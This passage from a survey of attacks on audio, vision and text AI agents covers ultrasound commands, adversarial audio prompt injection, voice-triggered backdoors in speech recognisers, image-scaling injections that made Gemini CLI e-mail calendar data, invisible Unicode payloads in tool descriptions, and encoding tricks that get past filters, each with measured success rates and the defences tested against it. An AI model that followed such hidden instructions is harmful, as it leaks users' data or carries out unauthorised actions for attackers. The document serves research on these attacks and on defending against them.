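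These are the best results for any defence tested on real phones, but the tests measured only whether the defence stopped an attacker from waking the assistant, not whether it would garble a command sent to an assistant already awake. Liu and colleagues did not try an adaptive attack or give figures for battery use, which matters because the defence's signal has to play all the time.

Ultrasound may also harm people and animals nearby. Zhang, Ji and colleagues criticised an earlier proposal to cancel attacks with constant ultrasound, because other research had linked such exposure to headaches, nausea and hearing loss, and because it can drive away cats and dogs. It is unclear how far these concerns apply to a quiet signal from a phone.

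### Checking the voice or requiring a touch

Speaker verification checks whether a voice belongs to the device's owner. It offers limited protection because assistants apply it only to the wake word. Xia and colleagues knew of no assistant that also checked the voice giving the command.

The check on the wake word can be weak too. Zhang and colleagues trained Siri on one synthetic voice and then played "Hey Siri" in 89 others. Siri accepted 35 of them, or 39%, although nobody had designed those voices to resemble the first. This was a single test on an iPhone 4s, and current assistants may be stricter, but voice cloning has also improved. Liu and colleagues needed only a few seconds of the victim's speech to produce a wake word that usually passed.

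Sugawara and colleagues found that many voice-controlled systems did not authenticate users. Others asked for a PIN to confirm sensitive actions but let an attacker keep guessing until one worked.

Requiring a button press to wake the assistant is a stronger barrier, because these attacks all assume that the attacker can't touch the device. DolphinAttack's commands still worked on nearly every device once somebody had woken the assistant by hand, but an attacker would have to send the command in the few seconds after the owner pressed the button, when the owner is probably looking at the screen. Requiring a press also prevents hands-free use, which is the main reason to have a voice assistant while driving or cooking, and which some disabled people depend on.

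Phone owners can get part of this protection from their settings. Yan and colleagues note that Android and iOS both let people turn off the assistant while the phone is locked. This prevents SurfingAttack as long as the owner locks the phone every time they put it down. Google Assistant also has a milder option that leaves the assistant on but stops it from revealing personal information, such as text messages, until someone unlocks the phone. The lock has to require a PIN, a pattern or a password, because a swipe gives no protection.

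The right tablecloth can protect against attacks sent through a table. Yan and colleagues made 20 attempts through each of several coverings. A tablecloth with a plastic front and a non-woven backing stopped all 20, an ordinary polyester tablecloth stopped only one, and a hard plastic phone case stopped two.

### What manufacturers did, and use outside laboratories

Sugawara and colleagues told Google, Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Tesla, Ford, the lock maker August and the microphone supplier Analog Devices about Light Commands before publishing it. They also stayed in contact with the US cybersecurity team for industrial systems (ICS-CERT) and the US Food and Drug Administration. Everyone involved agreed to make the findings public on 4 November 2019.

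Changes that manufacturers made in response to these attacks are harder to find. In March 2019, Google stopped people from unlocking a phone by saying "OK Google" and introduced the setting for personal information on the lock screen. Yan and colleagues describe this as an obstacle to their attack but don't suggest that Google made the change because of ultrasound. SUAD's success on recent phones from several manufacturers suggests that phone microphones still had no general fix by 2025.

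There is also little evidence that criminals have used inaudible commands. WeLiveSecurity's *Hear no evil* (June 2023) stated that there were no reports of anyone using NUIT for pranks or crime. This covers only one attack, which UTSA's *Uncovering the unheard* (2023) had announced less than three months earlier. Victims might also fail to recognise an attack, since an assistant acting on a silent command looks much like one that has misheard a conversation, as the Echo did in Portland.

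## Altered sound that models hear as instructions

An attacker can also hide an instruction in ordinary audio, such as a song, a podcast or a recorded meeting, by altering the recording slightly. A listener might notice a faint echo, if anything, but the model responds as if somebody had given it an instruction. Unlike an inaudible command, this attack doesn't depend on how a microphone distorts sound, so it works even when the user uploads a file. A better microphone would not prevent it because the weakness is in the model.

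In 2018, Carlini and Wagner published attacks that altered a recording so that a speech recogniser transcribed it as words the attacker chose. Later researchers made the changes harder to hear and more likely to work when the recording was played aloud in a room, according to a survey by Wang and colleagues.

Audio-native models make such attacks more dangerous because the same model may both process the sound and choose the tools. An altered recording can then lead to a tool call with no transcript in between.

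### Taking over a model through a recording

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, tested an attack called AudioHijack on 13 audio-native models. In their scenario, a user gives an assistant a task involving a recording, such as transcribing a meeting or identifying a piece of music. The attacker has tampered with the recording but can't see or change the user's request. The user might have found the recording online, and some agents fetch audio from web pages and messages on their own.

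The attacker also needs the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, to work out which changes will have the desired effect. Many developers publish these. Since the attacker doesn't know what the user will ask, the same recording has to work with any request. Chen and colleagues therefore tested each recording with 100 requests they hadn't used to prepare it.

They tried to make the models misbehave in six ways: claiming to hear nothing, refusing the request, stating a falsehood, passing on a phishing link, adopting a persona, and misusing a tool. Average success ranged from 79% to 96%, depending on the goal. One model, SpeechGPT, was much harder to manipulate, with average success rates of 15% to 42%. It represents sound with only 1,000 units, while two similar models use more than 16,300, so the attacker had less room for fine adjustments.

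Three of the models could call tools. The ranges below cover two versions of the attack.

| Unauthorised action | Ultravox-v5 | Phi-4-Multimodal | Voxtral-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the web | 99–100% | 91–92% | 91–96% |
| Download a file | 86–100% | 78–83% | 89–95% |
| Read the calendar, then e-mail it to the attacker | 95% | 83% | 59% |

Voxtral-Mini's 59% is low because the model often asked the user to confirm before it sent the e-mail, although nobody had added this step as a defence against AudioHijack. Unlike the Echo's questions in Portland, this check would be independent of the original error, because the attacker controls the recording but not the user's answer. Someone who had asked for the name of a song would probably refuse to e-mail their calendar to a stranger. But the model did not always ask, and it still carried out most of the attacks.

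Chen and colleagues then tried the attack on three commercial voice agents, which they reached through the companies' programming interfaces.

| Agent | Recordings prepared on | Tool misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure's Phi-4-Multimodal | The published version of the same model | 58% |
| Mistral's Voxtral-Mini | The published version of the same model | 65% |
| Mistral's Voxtral-Small | Voxtral-Mini | 41% |

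These figures overstate how often a new recording would succeed, because Chen and colleagues used only recordings that had already worked on their own copy of a model. The 41% is still notable because Voxtral-Small has a different and much larger language model than the one used to prepare the recordings, though the two Mistral models share the component that processes sound. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the attack does not yet transfer well between unrelated models, so their results don't show that it would work on a model whose developer keeps all its parameters secret. They also tested simple agents with a few tools, not finished products such as phones or smart speakers. They reported the weakness to both companies.

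### Would a listener notice?

Chen and colleagues call the changes imperceptible based on acoustic measurements, but they did not test this on people. The altered sound had more than 700 times the power of the changes. They measured the changes against a copy of the original with ordinary room echo added, so this figure does not count the echo as one of the changes. A listener who knew a song well might notice that it sounded slightly different, but few people would suspect an attack.

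Lengthening the recording from one minute to ten, without lengthening the altered part, also reduced how often the attack made the smallest model claim to hear nothing, from 97% to 58%. Altering a longer stretch recovered most of the loss.

An attacker could instead read an instruction aloud, but that seems to work less well. *Render Before Reading* (2026), a study of defences against prompt injection, tested converting untrusted text to speech before a model receives it. The conversion reduced the success rate of planted instructions from 27.3% to 1.3% for GPT-Audio mini and from 50.5% to 15.8% for Qwen3.5 Omni Plus. The trusted instructions stayed in text, which may have helped the models separate them from the spoken material. A voice assistant doesn't have that advantage, because its user's requests are also speech. Still, the contrast suggests that AudioHijack does more than exploit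 a general tendency to obey any voice in a recording.

### Defences against AudioHijack

Chen and colleagues adapted several existing defences and added one of their own.

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Put examples of attacks in the model's instructions | Success fell by less than 7 points for most goals |
| Ask the model whether its reply fits the request | Caught 28% of attacks, with false alarms on 4% of ordinary recordings |
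| Distort the recording and compare the model's outputs | Little better than guessing |
| Mask part of the sound and compare the model's outputs | At the balanced setting, missed 21% to 36% of attacks and raised false alarms at the same rate |
| Examine which parts of the input influenced the reply | Caught 93% of attacks, or 69% when the attacker knew of the defence |

The self-check uses only the request and the reply. A planted reply such as "I can't help with that" looks normal, and the check missed nearly all attacks of this kind. It was better at detecting openly malicious replies. Even so, if one recording in a thousand were altered, a check with these error rates would raise about 140 false alarms for every attack it caught.

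WaveGuard, a defence for speech recognisers, distorts the recording because small distortions often destroy a planted signal but leave ordinary speech intelligible. Chen and colleagues suggest that it failed against AudioHijack because the distortions did not remove the attack's echo-like changes. This failure is a reason for caution about much of the literature, since Wang and colleagues find that most defences against altered audio have been tested only on speech recognition and similar tasks, not on agents.

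The most successful detector examines the language model's attention, a set of weights that affect how much each part of the input contributes to the next word. AudioHijack works partly by shifting attention from the user's request towards the recording. The detector learned to identify that shift, and 98% of the recordings it flagged had been altered.

Chen and colleagues then tried an adaptive attack that drew attention less strongly. The detector caught only 69% of these recordings, and the share of its alarms that were correct fell to 90%. The attacker's success rate dropped by at most ten points, a fairly small loss. The detector also needs access to the model's internal calculations. Microsoft or Mistral could run it on their own services, but a developer who receives only the model's replies could not.

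### Playing altered sound through the air

AudioHijack delivers its altered sound as a digital file. A loudspeaker, a room and a microphone would all distort the alterations, so an attack that works on a file may fail when the sound is played aloud. Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack could survive this distortion in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*. They played a few seconds of specially prepared noise through a laptop's speaker, recorded it with an iPhone 15 and gave the recording to Qwen2-Audio, an audio-native model whose parameters they had.

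The noise never worked when they prepared it without allowing for these distortions, but it worked in all ten runs when they allowed for several kinds. Telling the model to ignore background noise did not change the success rate.

The 100% success rate comes from a narrow test. The model had no tools to call, and a run counted as a success if the model's output contained the attacker's chosen phrase, such as "Hey Qwen". The ten runs also appear to have used the same recording, so they provide little evidence of how often the attack would work in other rooms or on other phones. Sadasivan and colleagues did not ask listeners whether the noise sounded suspicious.

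The same researchers also made noise that interferes with a user's own request. When they added it digitally to clear speech, the model's transcripts had an average word error rate of 55% relative to its transcripts without noise, compared with 21% for random noise with the same maximum amplitude. An attacker could use such noise to make an assistant unreliable, which is easier than making it carry out a particular command.

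Compression was the most effective defence. When Sadasivan and colleagues compressed and restored the phone's recording with EnCodec, a neural audio compressor, the attack failed at every setting they tried. Changing the recording's sample rate also stopped it. But they had not designed the noise to survive either step, and they warn that an attacker who knew of the defence could do so. Wang and colleagues cite work in which altered audio survived lossy compression, which discards some detail.

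### Speech planted while the user is talking

An attacker without access to the model's parameters can add a second voice while the user is speaking. In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on 11 audio-native models in a sandbox, where the models could request tools but not affect anything real. The researchers mixed each user request with a malicious one in ten ways. On average, the models followed the malicious request 49% of the time.

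That average includes two kinds of inaudible command. Grouping the ten methods by what a person would hear gives a clearer picture.

| What a person would hear | Average success | Success with the researchers' defence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76% | 18% |
| Noise or badly distorted speech | 34% | 7% |
| Speech that is hard to follow (a foreign language, a dialect or very fast speech) | 57% | 23% |

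The eight audible methods alone had an average success rate of 43%. Foreign speech was among the most successful, at 72%. It requires no hidden signal, because the model understands more languages than the user does. In single trials with three further models, foreign speech worked in 10 of 12 cases at distances of two to five metres.

More capable models were often easier to attack. Gemini 3 Pro followed the malicious request most often, at 69%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite least often, at 27%. But without an attack, Flash-Lite completed only 42% of ordinary requests, compared with 93% for Gemini 3 Pro, so part of its apparent resistance was probably a failure to understand either speaker.

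The user might still notice that something had gone wrong, because the models completed only 25% of users' requests during an attack, compared with 76% without one. A person who asks for the weather and gets no forecast may become suspicious, but by then the agent may already have sent a message or shared a location.

Liu and colleagues also tested the attacks on 20 volunteers from their laboratory, who used a Doubao AI smartphone while malicious commands played. The volunteers often noticed the distorted sounds. With foreign or dialect speech, they might notice a voice but not understand it. Such speech is easier to notice than a subtle change to a song, but it may be hidden well enough in a restaurant, where people expect to hear other conversations.

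Adding warnings to the model's instructions gave limited protection. The researchers' own defence works on the sound before the agent receives it, in three steps:

1. It separates the mixture into two tracks, one for the user and one for any other source.
2. It checks whether the two tracks contain different voices.
3. It transcribes the second track and checks whether it contains meaningful speech.

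If all three checks point to a second speaker, the defence blocks the request. It needs no earlier sample of the user's voice, but it can't distinguish a malicious speaker from an innocent one. On recordings of traffic, a bus, a station and a park, it wrongly blocked at most 1.5% of ordinary requests. It blocked 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in an office meeting. Liu and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm in such cases, which would interrupt about one request in three during a meeting.

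The defence also assumes that the attacker's voice differs from the user's. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a replayed recording or a good clone of the user's voice could weaken the defence, but they tested neither.

### A speech model that inserts the instruction itself

All these attacks require someone to alter or add sound, but an attacker who can tamper with the speech model beforehand doesn't need to. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) retrained speech models so that one person's ordinary voice triggered them to add a request for a $5,000 bank transfer to the end of the transcript. The models added nothing for almost everyone else.

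The attacker needs recordings of the target's voice and a way to get the tampered model into use, for instance as an insider at the company that adapts it. After that, the attacker needs no access to the target's device or conversations.

The main experiment targeted the actor Judi Dench, whose voice is in a public research collection. Krčo and colleagues tested the tampered models on recordings they had not used in the retraining. They then passed up to 32 of the altered transcripts from each of three training runs to unmodified language-model agents that could make transfers in a simulated bank. The last four columns show how often each agent made the transfer when the transcript contained the instruction.

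| Tampered speech model | Inserted for the target | Inserted for other people | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Claude Haiku | Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 93.2% | 1.7% | 57.3% | 70.8% | 47.9% | 82.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 77.4% | 3.3% | 94.8% | 70.8% | 48.9% | 76.0% |

With the two stages combined for Whisper, a transfer occurs in roughly 45% of the target's recordings with Haiku and 77% with Opus. The attacker needs only one transfer, and at 45% per request, the chance of at least one in five requests would be about 95% if the requests were independent.

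The results depend on the voice. When Krčo and colleagues trained Whisper to replace the target's words with a fixed phrase, it did so for 90% of Dench's recordings but only 50% to 68% of four other actors' recordings. The agents' results also varied between training runs, especially when GPT-4o was used with Whisper. GPT-4o is an old model now, so a current agent might respond differently to an unexpected transfer request.

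### Why checking the agent is not enough

Testing the agent can't reveal this attack because the agent is unchanged and behaves correctly when given an accurate transcript. The altered transcript puts a request for a transfer where the user's requests normally appear, and the agent is meant to carry out such requests. A defence that separates the user's instructions from untrusted material doesn't help either, because the planted sentence appears as the user's own words.

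The transcripts would show the unexpected request but not its cause, because the trigger is the sound of a voice, which a transcript doesn't record. An engineer who tried to reproduce the fault by reading the same words aloud would probably get a perfect transcript.

A person who compared the recording with the transcript would find a sentence that nobody spoke. An independent speech recogniser could automate this check, provided the attacker had not tampered with it too. An agent could also flag an unusual transfer without knowing where the request came from, but it would need a rule about transfers because the text itself looks legitimate.

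Krčo and colleagues also trained Whisper to make a subtler change by adding or removing a "not" when the target spoke, which reverses the meaning of a sentence by changing only a word or two. This worked in 35% of the recordings where such a change was possible. Negation errors were the most damaging kind in SpeechEvalX. This change would also be harder to find, because a reader who noticed it in a transcript would probably take it for an ordinary mishearing.

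The tampering did reduce general accuracy. On one public set of recordings, Whisper's word error rate rose from 6.7% to 13.2% in the version that replaced the target's words, and to 19.7% in the version that changed negations. A company would see the drop if it compared its model with the original, but without the original it might just conclude that the model was mediocre.

Retraining on clean speech is the best remedy so far. Krčo and colleagues tried it on models that replaced the target's words, with two of the other actors as targets. In Whisper, it cut the replacement rate from 55% for one actor and 66% for the other to at most 2.3%, even when the new training data did not include the target's voice. It worked less well on Qwen2.5-Omni. After retraining on one set of clean speech, that model still replaced the words in 19% of one actor's recordings and 46% of the other's. Only data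 that included the target's own voice removed the behaviour for both actors, and a company unaware of the attack cannot know whose voice to include.

One defence disguises the speaker's voice before transcription by converting the speech to text and reading it out in a different voice. This initially cut Whisper's rate to zero for one of the actors, but the rate returned to 64% when Krčo and colleagues included disguised recordings in the tampering.

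## When the person, the filter and the model see different content

Software often converts content after a person or filter has checked it but before a model uses it. A person may approve a full-size photograph while the model receives a smaller copy, or a filter may search a message for forbidden words before another program splits it up for the model. If the conversion changes the meaning, the check does not apply to what the model receives, and the model may act wrongly even if it interprets its input perfectly.

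### Why shrinking a picture can change it

Many image models accept only pictures of a fixed size or up to a maximum size, so software shrinks larger pictures first. The two pictures below have sixteen pixels each, with 0 for black and 10 for white.

| Vertical stripes | Horizontal stripes |
|---|---|
| 10 0 10 0 | 10 10 10 10 |
| 10 0 10 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| 10 0 10 0 | 10 10 10 10 |
| 10 0 10 0 | 0 0 0 0 |

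To halve the width and height, software turns each two-by-two block into one pixel. If it keeps only the top-left pixel of each block, it ignores 12 of the 16 pixels and both pictures become solid white. If it averages each block, it uses every pixel, but both pictures become plain grey. Either way, the smaller pictures don't show which way the stripes ran.

Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, worked out how much of a picture the common methods use. Each pixel in the small copy is a weighted average over a window of pixels in the original. If each side becomes *s* times shorter and the window is *w* pixels wide, then:

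share of pixels used ≤ (*w* / *s*)²

Suppose software shrinks a picture from 2,240 pixels square to 224, the size the image classifier VGG19 expects. The simplest method copies the nearest original pixel for each new one, so it uses at most 1% of the picture. In the libraries OpenCV and TensorFlow, the smoother bilinear and bicubic methods had fixed windows of 2×2 and 4×4 pixels, so they used at most 4% and 16%.

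An attacker who knows the resizing method and the final size can alter only the pixels that determine the small copy. A full-size picture of a cat still looks like a cat, but the small copy shows a dog. The classifier correctly reports a dog, so a more accurate classifier would also report a dog.

Quiring and colleagues showed altered pictures to 36 people. When OpenCV or TensorFlow shrank the pictures more than fivefold, people missed most of the alterations. Pillow, another library, widens its bilinear and bicubic windows as the picture shrinks, which forces an attacker to change many more pixels. With Pillow, people noticed the hidden picture every time.

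The researchers recommend averaging whole blocks of pixels, which gives every pixel equal weight. When they adapted their attacks to this method, the attacks still produced the intended small picture every time, but they changed the original so much that the hidden picture was visible in it. The defence therefore depends on somebody looking at the original. If nobody does, the attacker doesn't need to hide the intended picture and can submit it directly.

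Their other main defence replaces each influential pixel with the median of its neighbours. It stopped every ordinary attack and restored the original label for at least 99.6% of the altered pictures. Adaptive attacks began to work only after changing about 40% of the neighbouring pixels, which left obvious traces. But *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* reports that most such defences fail when an attack also exploits weaknesses in the model that receives the scaled-down picture.

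### Hidden instructions in shrunken pictures

In August 2025, the security company Trail of Bits attacked commercial AI products with images in which written instructions appeared once the images were shrunk (*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*). In the main demonstration, a user uploaded a harmless-looking picture to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. The shrunken copy contained instructions, and the assistant followed them by e-mailing the user's Google Calendar data to the attacker.

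The theft also depended on a default setting in Zapier, the service that connected the assistant to the calendar. The setting approved every tool call without asking the user. Trail of Bits also demonstrated the attack on Vertex AI Studio, Gemini's website and programming interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and the AI service Genspark, but doesn't give success rates. Gemini CLI showed the user no preview, and Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size picture instead of the copy that the model received.

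In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (November 2026), Zhao, Ji and colleagues measured how often hidden text appears as a picture shrinks. They combined 30 hidden messages with 10 kinds of scene to make 300 test pictures. They then asked four closed models to describe each picture and any text in it, first at 512 pixels square and then after shrinking. They counted an attack as successful if the model missed the message at full size but reported it from the small copy.

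| Size after shrinking | Average success |
|---|---|
| 64 pixels square | 58.75% |
| 128 pixels square | 17.68% |
| 224 pixels square | 6.85% |
| 336 pixels square | 5.60% |

At the smallest size, success ranged from 54% for Gemini 3 Flash to 63% for Qwen3.5-Plus. Zhao and colleagues chose that size as a stress test and don't suggest that commercial models normally shrink pictures so much. All the originals were the same size, so the results don't show what would happen with a much larger picture after an equally severe reduction. The researchers tested only whether models reported the text, so the results also don't establish that a person would miss it.

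A model that reports a hidden message does not necessarily obey it. When Zhao and colleagues put the pictures on web pages, Gemini 3 Flash detected the hidden instruction in 68% of cases but took a relevant harmful action in only 4%. GPT-4o detected it in 30% and acted in 3.7%. Comparison pictures led to such actions in 2.3% of cases for Gemini and 1.7% for GPT-4o, so the attack added only five or six harmful actions per 300 cases for each agent. *Chameleon* (2025) reports a much higher success rate, 84.5%, against Gemini 2.5 Flash.

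### Different pictures that become identical

The striped pictures become identical after shrinking, although the question "Which way do the stripes run?" has a different answer for each. In September 2026, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Interface Aliases*, worked out when this can happen in real image models. Before rounding, common shrinking methods only multiply brightness values by fixed weights and add them up. Let *K* stand for that calculation, *x* for a picture and *d* for a set of changes to its pixels. Then:

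*K*(*x* + *d*) = *K*(*x*) + *K*(*d*)

If the changes cancel out, so that *K*(*d*) is zero, the altered and original pictures produce exactly the same small copy. For the stripes, *d* is the difference between the two grids, and this difference averages to zero in every block.

If a picture is large enough, some set of pixel changes will always cancel out when it is shrunk, but those changes may be too large for a real image. Brightness normally runs from 0 to 255, so no pixel can change by more than 255. When each side shrinks by a factor of 1.5, the smallest changes that cancel exceed five billion for several common shrinking methods. Cakiroglu and colleagues examined 20 set-ups that used bicubic shrinking. They could make different pictures shrink to the same image in the 17 set-ups with whole-number ratios, and proved that their method could not do so in the three with fractional ratios.

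They then made 45 pairs of pictures for three image models, for example by adding a third mark to a picture that had two. In every pair, the two pictures gave the model bit-for-bit identical input. None of the 147 control attempts produced a match.

However well it reasons, the model cannot distinguish such a pair. It gives any particular answer with the same probability for both pictures, so its average accuracy over the two is exactly 50%. If a share κ of all pairs in a test are identical in this way, the highest possible accuracy is 1 − κ/2, or 95% when 10% of the pairs are identical.

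Averaging makes it harder to plant a new picture in the small copy, but it doesn't solve this problem because it can still erase a detail that distinguishes two originals, as the grey squares show. The proof does not apply to a model that also receives the full-size picture.

Exact matches are probably rare in ordinary use, since photographs are seldom a suitable size. Cakiroglu and colleagues resized 200 test images to make matches possible, but even then they could make only 48 pairs, and the added marks were clearly legible in only eight of those.

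### Detail lost by accident

Ordinary shrinking often removes small print or distant objects from a picture, even when it doesn't make two different pictures identical. Schild and de Melo (2026) explain in *Can't Find Waldo* that even models designed for large pictures can use only a limited number of pieces, or tokens, to represent one. If a picture would exceed that limit, software shrinks or crops it, and the model may lose the detail it needs to answer.

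Schild and de Melo tested models from several families on 1,000 questions about images. They enlarged each picture 1.5 to 6 times, which added pixels but no information. Several models did better at 1.5 times the original size, then got worse at larger sizes. Adding blank space on all sides reduced accuracy by up to 10%, and extending the canvas in only one direction reduced it by 5% to 18%. These additions changed the shape of the canvas and the picture's place in the model's grid without changing the picture itself.

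An agent could zoom in to check for missed details, but it has to choose the right region. In a separate test on 1,280 ordinary items, Cakiroglu and colleagues had a model judge steps of reasoning about a picture. Telling it to look again or reason further made no measurable difference on average. Giving it a sharper view of one region reduced accuracy by 2.1 percentage points, while choosing the best of ten regions in hindsight raised it by 3.5 points.

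### Characters that people cannot see

Unicode, the standard for storing text, gives each character a number. A font turns those numbers into shapes for a person, while a tokenizer groups them into tokens for a language model. Some characters have no visible shape, so the model can receive text that the person doesn't see.

*Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) lists 130 of 235 Unicode control and formatting characters as invisible in a terminal, a text document and a CSV file. It warns that other programs may display some of them. Tokenizers do not necessarily remove these characters. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026), which presents a tokenizer for Indian languages, leaves it to the application to remove them.

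Rashidi (2026), in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, tested whether hidden text could pass through the window where a user approves a new set of tools. The window displays each tool's description, which the software also sends to the model. All eight techniques delivered unwanted text to the model, and four passed a filter that searched for suspicious phrases. Only one, which used invisible characters, passed the filter and also kept its text from appearing in the approval window. The results were the same with three independently written server libraries. The tests measured delivery, so they don't show how often a model would obey the text.

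Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, tested that next step on five models that are now old, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4. Graves asked them trivia questions that each contained an invisible instruction to give a different answer.

| What the model had | How often it gave only the hidden answer |
|---|---|
| No tools and no hint | 0% to 1.1% |
| A tool for running code, but no hint | 0% to 11% |
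| The tool and instructions for decoding | Up to 98–100% in the most vulnerable cases |

With the tool, a model could write a short program to turn the invisible characters back into ordinary letters. Someone who controls only a web page can't normally add decoding instructions to the trusted part of the prompt, so the danger from web pages is lower than the highest rates would imply. An attacker who controls a tool's description has more influence, but a visible explanation of how to decode invisible text might make a reviewer suspicious.

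Deleting every invisible character would stop the attack but damage legitimate text. Some Indian scripts need invisible joiners to display correctly, and so do emoji made from several smaller ones. Graves recommends removing the particular characters and sequences that carry hidden messages.

### Text that means different things to a filter and a model

A filter can also miss visible text because the same words can be stored in several forms. Normalisation converts some of these to a single form. Unicode defines a cautious version, NFC, and another, NFKC, that merges more forms.

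| Stored text | After NFC | After NFKC |
|---|---|---|
| Å, stored as "A" plus a separate ring | Å as one character | Å as one character |
| 𝔗, a Gothic capital T | 𝔗 | T |
| 2⁵ | 2⁵ | 25 |
| а, a Cyrillic letter | а | а |

The examples of Å and 𝔗 come from *Stringalign* (2026), which presents a tool for comparing transcripts. If a filter normalizes text with NFKC but the model receives the original, the two can process different text. NFKC can also change a value, since it turns 2⁵, which is 32, into 25. Neither NFC nor NFKC converts a Cyrillic "а" to a Latin "a", so a filter needs a separate list of look-alikes to catch it.

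Even when a filter and a model receive identical characters, their tokenizers may split them differently. GPT-4's tokenizer, for example, splits "1337" into "133" and "7", while others split it into single digits. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) trained 14 small language models that were identical except for their tokenizers and tested them on about 5,000 questions. Look-alike characters, typing errors and unusual formatting affected the models differently, although all of them performed poorly on special Unicode formatting. *TokSuite* did not test security filters, but a filter built on one tokenizer could plausibly fail on text that a model with another tokenizer processes correctly.

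Language models can also decode text after a filter has checked it. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) describes this as a gap between where filters inspect text and where the system interprets it. Schwarz encoded a harmless sentence about the risks of wheat beer in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The sentence was phrased as an instruction, but the models only had to decode it.

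All three models almost always decoded the sentence. When Schwarz presented the task as a riddle, DeepSeek V3.2 went beyond decoding in 35 of 100 trials, GPT-4o in 24 and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 8. When Schwarz presented the same text as code to analyse, none did so in 300 trials. The encoding alone therefore didn't make the models follow the sentence. The models had no tools, so the test didn't measure whether decoded text would lead to an action.

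Misspellings create a similar gap. In another of Schwarz's tests, the same models understood a request for a phishing e-mail in at least 99 of 100 trials, even though the word "phishing" was misspelled. A filter that searched for the exact word would have missed the request.

### Characters broken into pieces

Software can also corrupt a model's output by accident when decoding it into text. UTF-8, the usual encoding for Unicode, stores each character in one to four bytes. Many tokenizers work with bytes, so a token can contain only part of a character. Software that decodes such a token by itself typically displays a replacement mark, �.

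Firestone, Ugare and colleagues (2025), in *UTF-8 Plumbing*, prove that any tokenizer with such incomplete tokens can produce malformed text. The core of the proof is short: a model can output one incomplete token and stop. They also prove that decoding two pieces of text, *a* and *b*, separately can give a different result from decoding them together:

decode(*a*) + decode(*b*) ≠ decode(*a* + *b*)

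For example, "Å" takes two bytes. If the bytes are in separate tokens and the software decodes each token as it arrives, the user sees replacement marks instead of the letter. Several widely used programs for running language models, including vLLM and SGLang, had this bug.

The same mistake could cause a filter that checks a reply as it arrives to check broken characters, while the user later receives correct ones. In a tool call, a broken character in a customer's name could make a database search fail. Software can avoid these false errors by waiting for the rest of a character before decoding it, but it still has to reject or repair text that is still malformed when the model stops.

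### Showing people what the model receives

Trail of Bits recommends showing users the exact picture that the model will receive, even in command-line tools. It also says that text in a picture should not trigger sensitive tool calls without the user's explicit confirmation. Rashidi similarly recommends that an approval window faithfully represent every character sent to the model. Raw character codes would be unreadable, but software could put a visible marker wherever it finds an invisible character.

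Neither tested how well people use such displays. The participants in Quiring and colleagues' study spotted hidden pictures when enough of the picture was visible, but they had been asked to identify what each image contained. Someone who approves dozens of files a day may look less carefully. A preview also can't help when an agent fetches pictures by itself, and a person can use it to notice lost detail only by comparing it with the original or already knowing what should be there.

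### Checking after conversion

Schwarz recommends treating decoded or converted content as untrusted until it has passed the same checks as the original input. This means running the filter on the small copy of a picture and checking text again after normalisation or decoding. Schwarz did not measure how well this works, but when separate software does the conversion, it lets the filter check the same content the model receives. When the model decodes a message internally, the filter has no decoded copy to check, so a later check can examine only the model's reply or tool call.

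Applications can also avoid disagreements by converting content once and giving the same copy to the person, the filter and the model. Ideally, a text filter would also use the model's tokenizer. Sharing one copy is difficult when a provider converts content on its own servers and the application developer may not know the method. Trail of Bits therefore prefers to limit the size of uploads so that they don't need shrinking, and advises against relying on whichever shrinking method seems least vulnerable.

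A shared copy ensures that the person, the filter and the model receive the same content, but that content may still differ from the original. If shrinking an image removes a warning label, or normalising text turns 2⁵ into 25, all three receive the same error. An application can reduce this risk by keeping the original and flagging any important difference between it and the converted copy.

### Comparing several scales

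Zhao and colleagues tested this kind of comparison for pictures. Their detector, ScaleGuard, extracts text from the full-size picture and from nine smaller copies, made at three sizes with three shrinking methods. It rejects the picture if the smaller copies consistently contain text that is missing at full size. They compared it with several simpler defences, using an open model and a different scoring method from their main experiment.

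| Defence | Attack success without it | Attack success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging whole blocks | 68% | 67% |
| Median of neighbouring pixels | 68% | 67% |
| JPEG compression, then averaging | 68% | 69% |
| Blurring | 68% | 67% |
| Masking random parts | 68% | 68% |
| ScaleGuard | 61.4% | 24.3% |
| ScaleGuard against an adapted attack | 42.5% | 15.0% |

Averaging did much better in the 2020 study because those attacks concentrated the hidden picture in a few pixels. Zhao and colleagues hid text in the broad pattern of a busy scene. Averaging preserves that pattern and removes the fine texture that disguises it.

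ScaleGuard's remaining failures are substantial, and the adaptive attacker had only one round of retraining. ScaleGuard rejected none of the 70 clean pictures in the main test, but with so few pictures the true false-alarm rate could be about 4%. It also must examine ten versions of every picture, and Zhao and colleagues don't report how long that takes.

Detection has worked better against the older kind of attack. In *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) reliably detected attacks that replaced the whole downscaled image, even when the attacker knew of the defence. Their methods also performed well against attacks that changed only a small part of the image.

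Comparing versions of a picture can reveal a problem only if the versions give different results. *VALD* (2026) presents a defence that compares a model's answers to several altered versions of a picture, and acknowledges that the method can settle on a wrong answer when every version produces the same error. Text that a model can extract at every size would also pass ScaleGuard's comparison, but a person looking at the original would have a better chance of noticing it.

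## How an error spreads through a chain of tool calls

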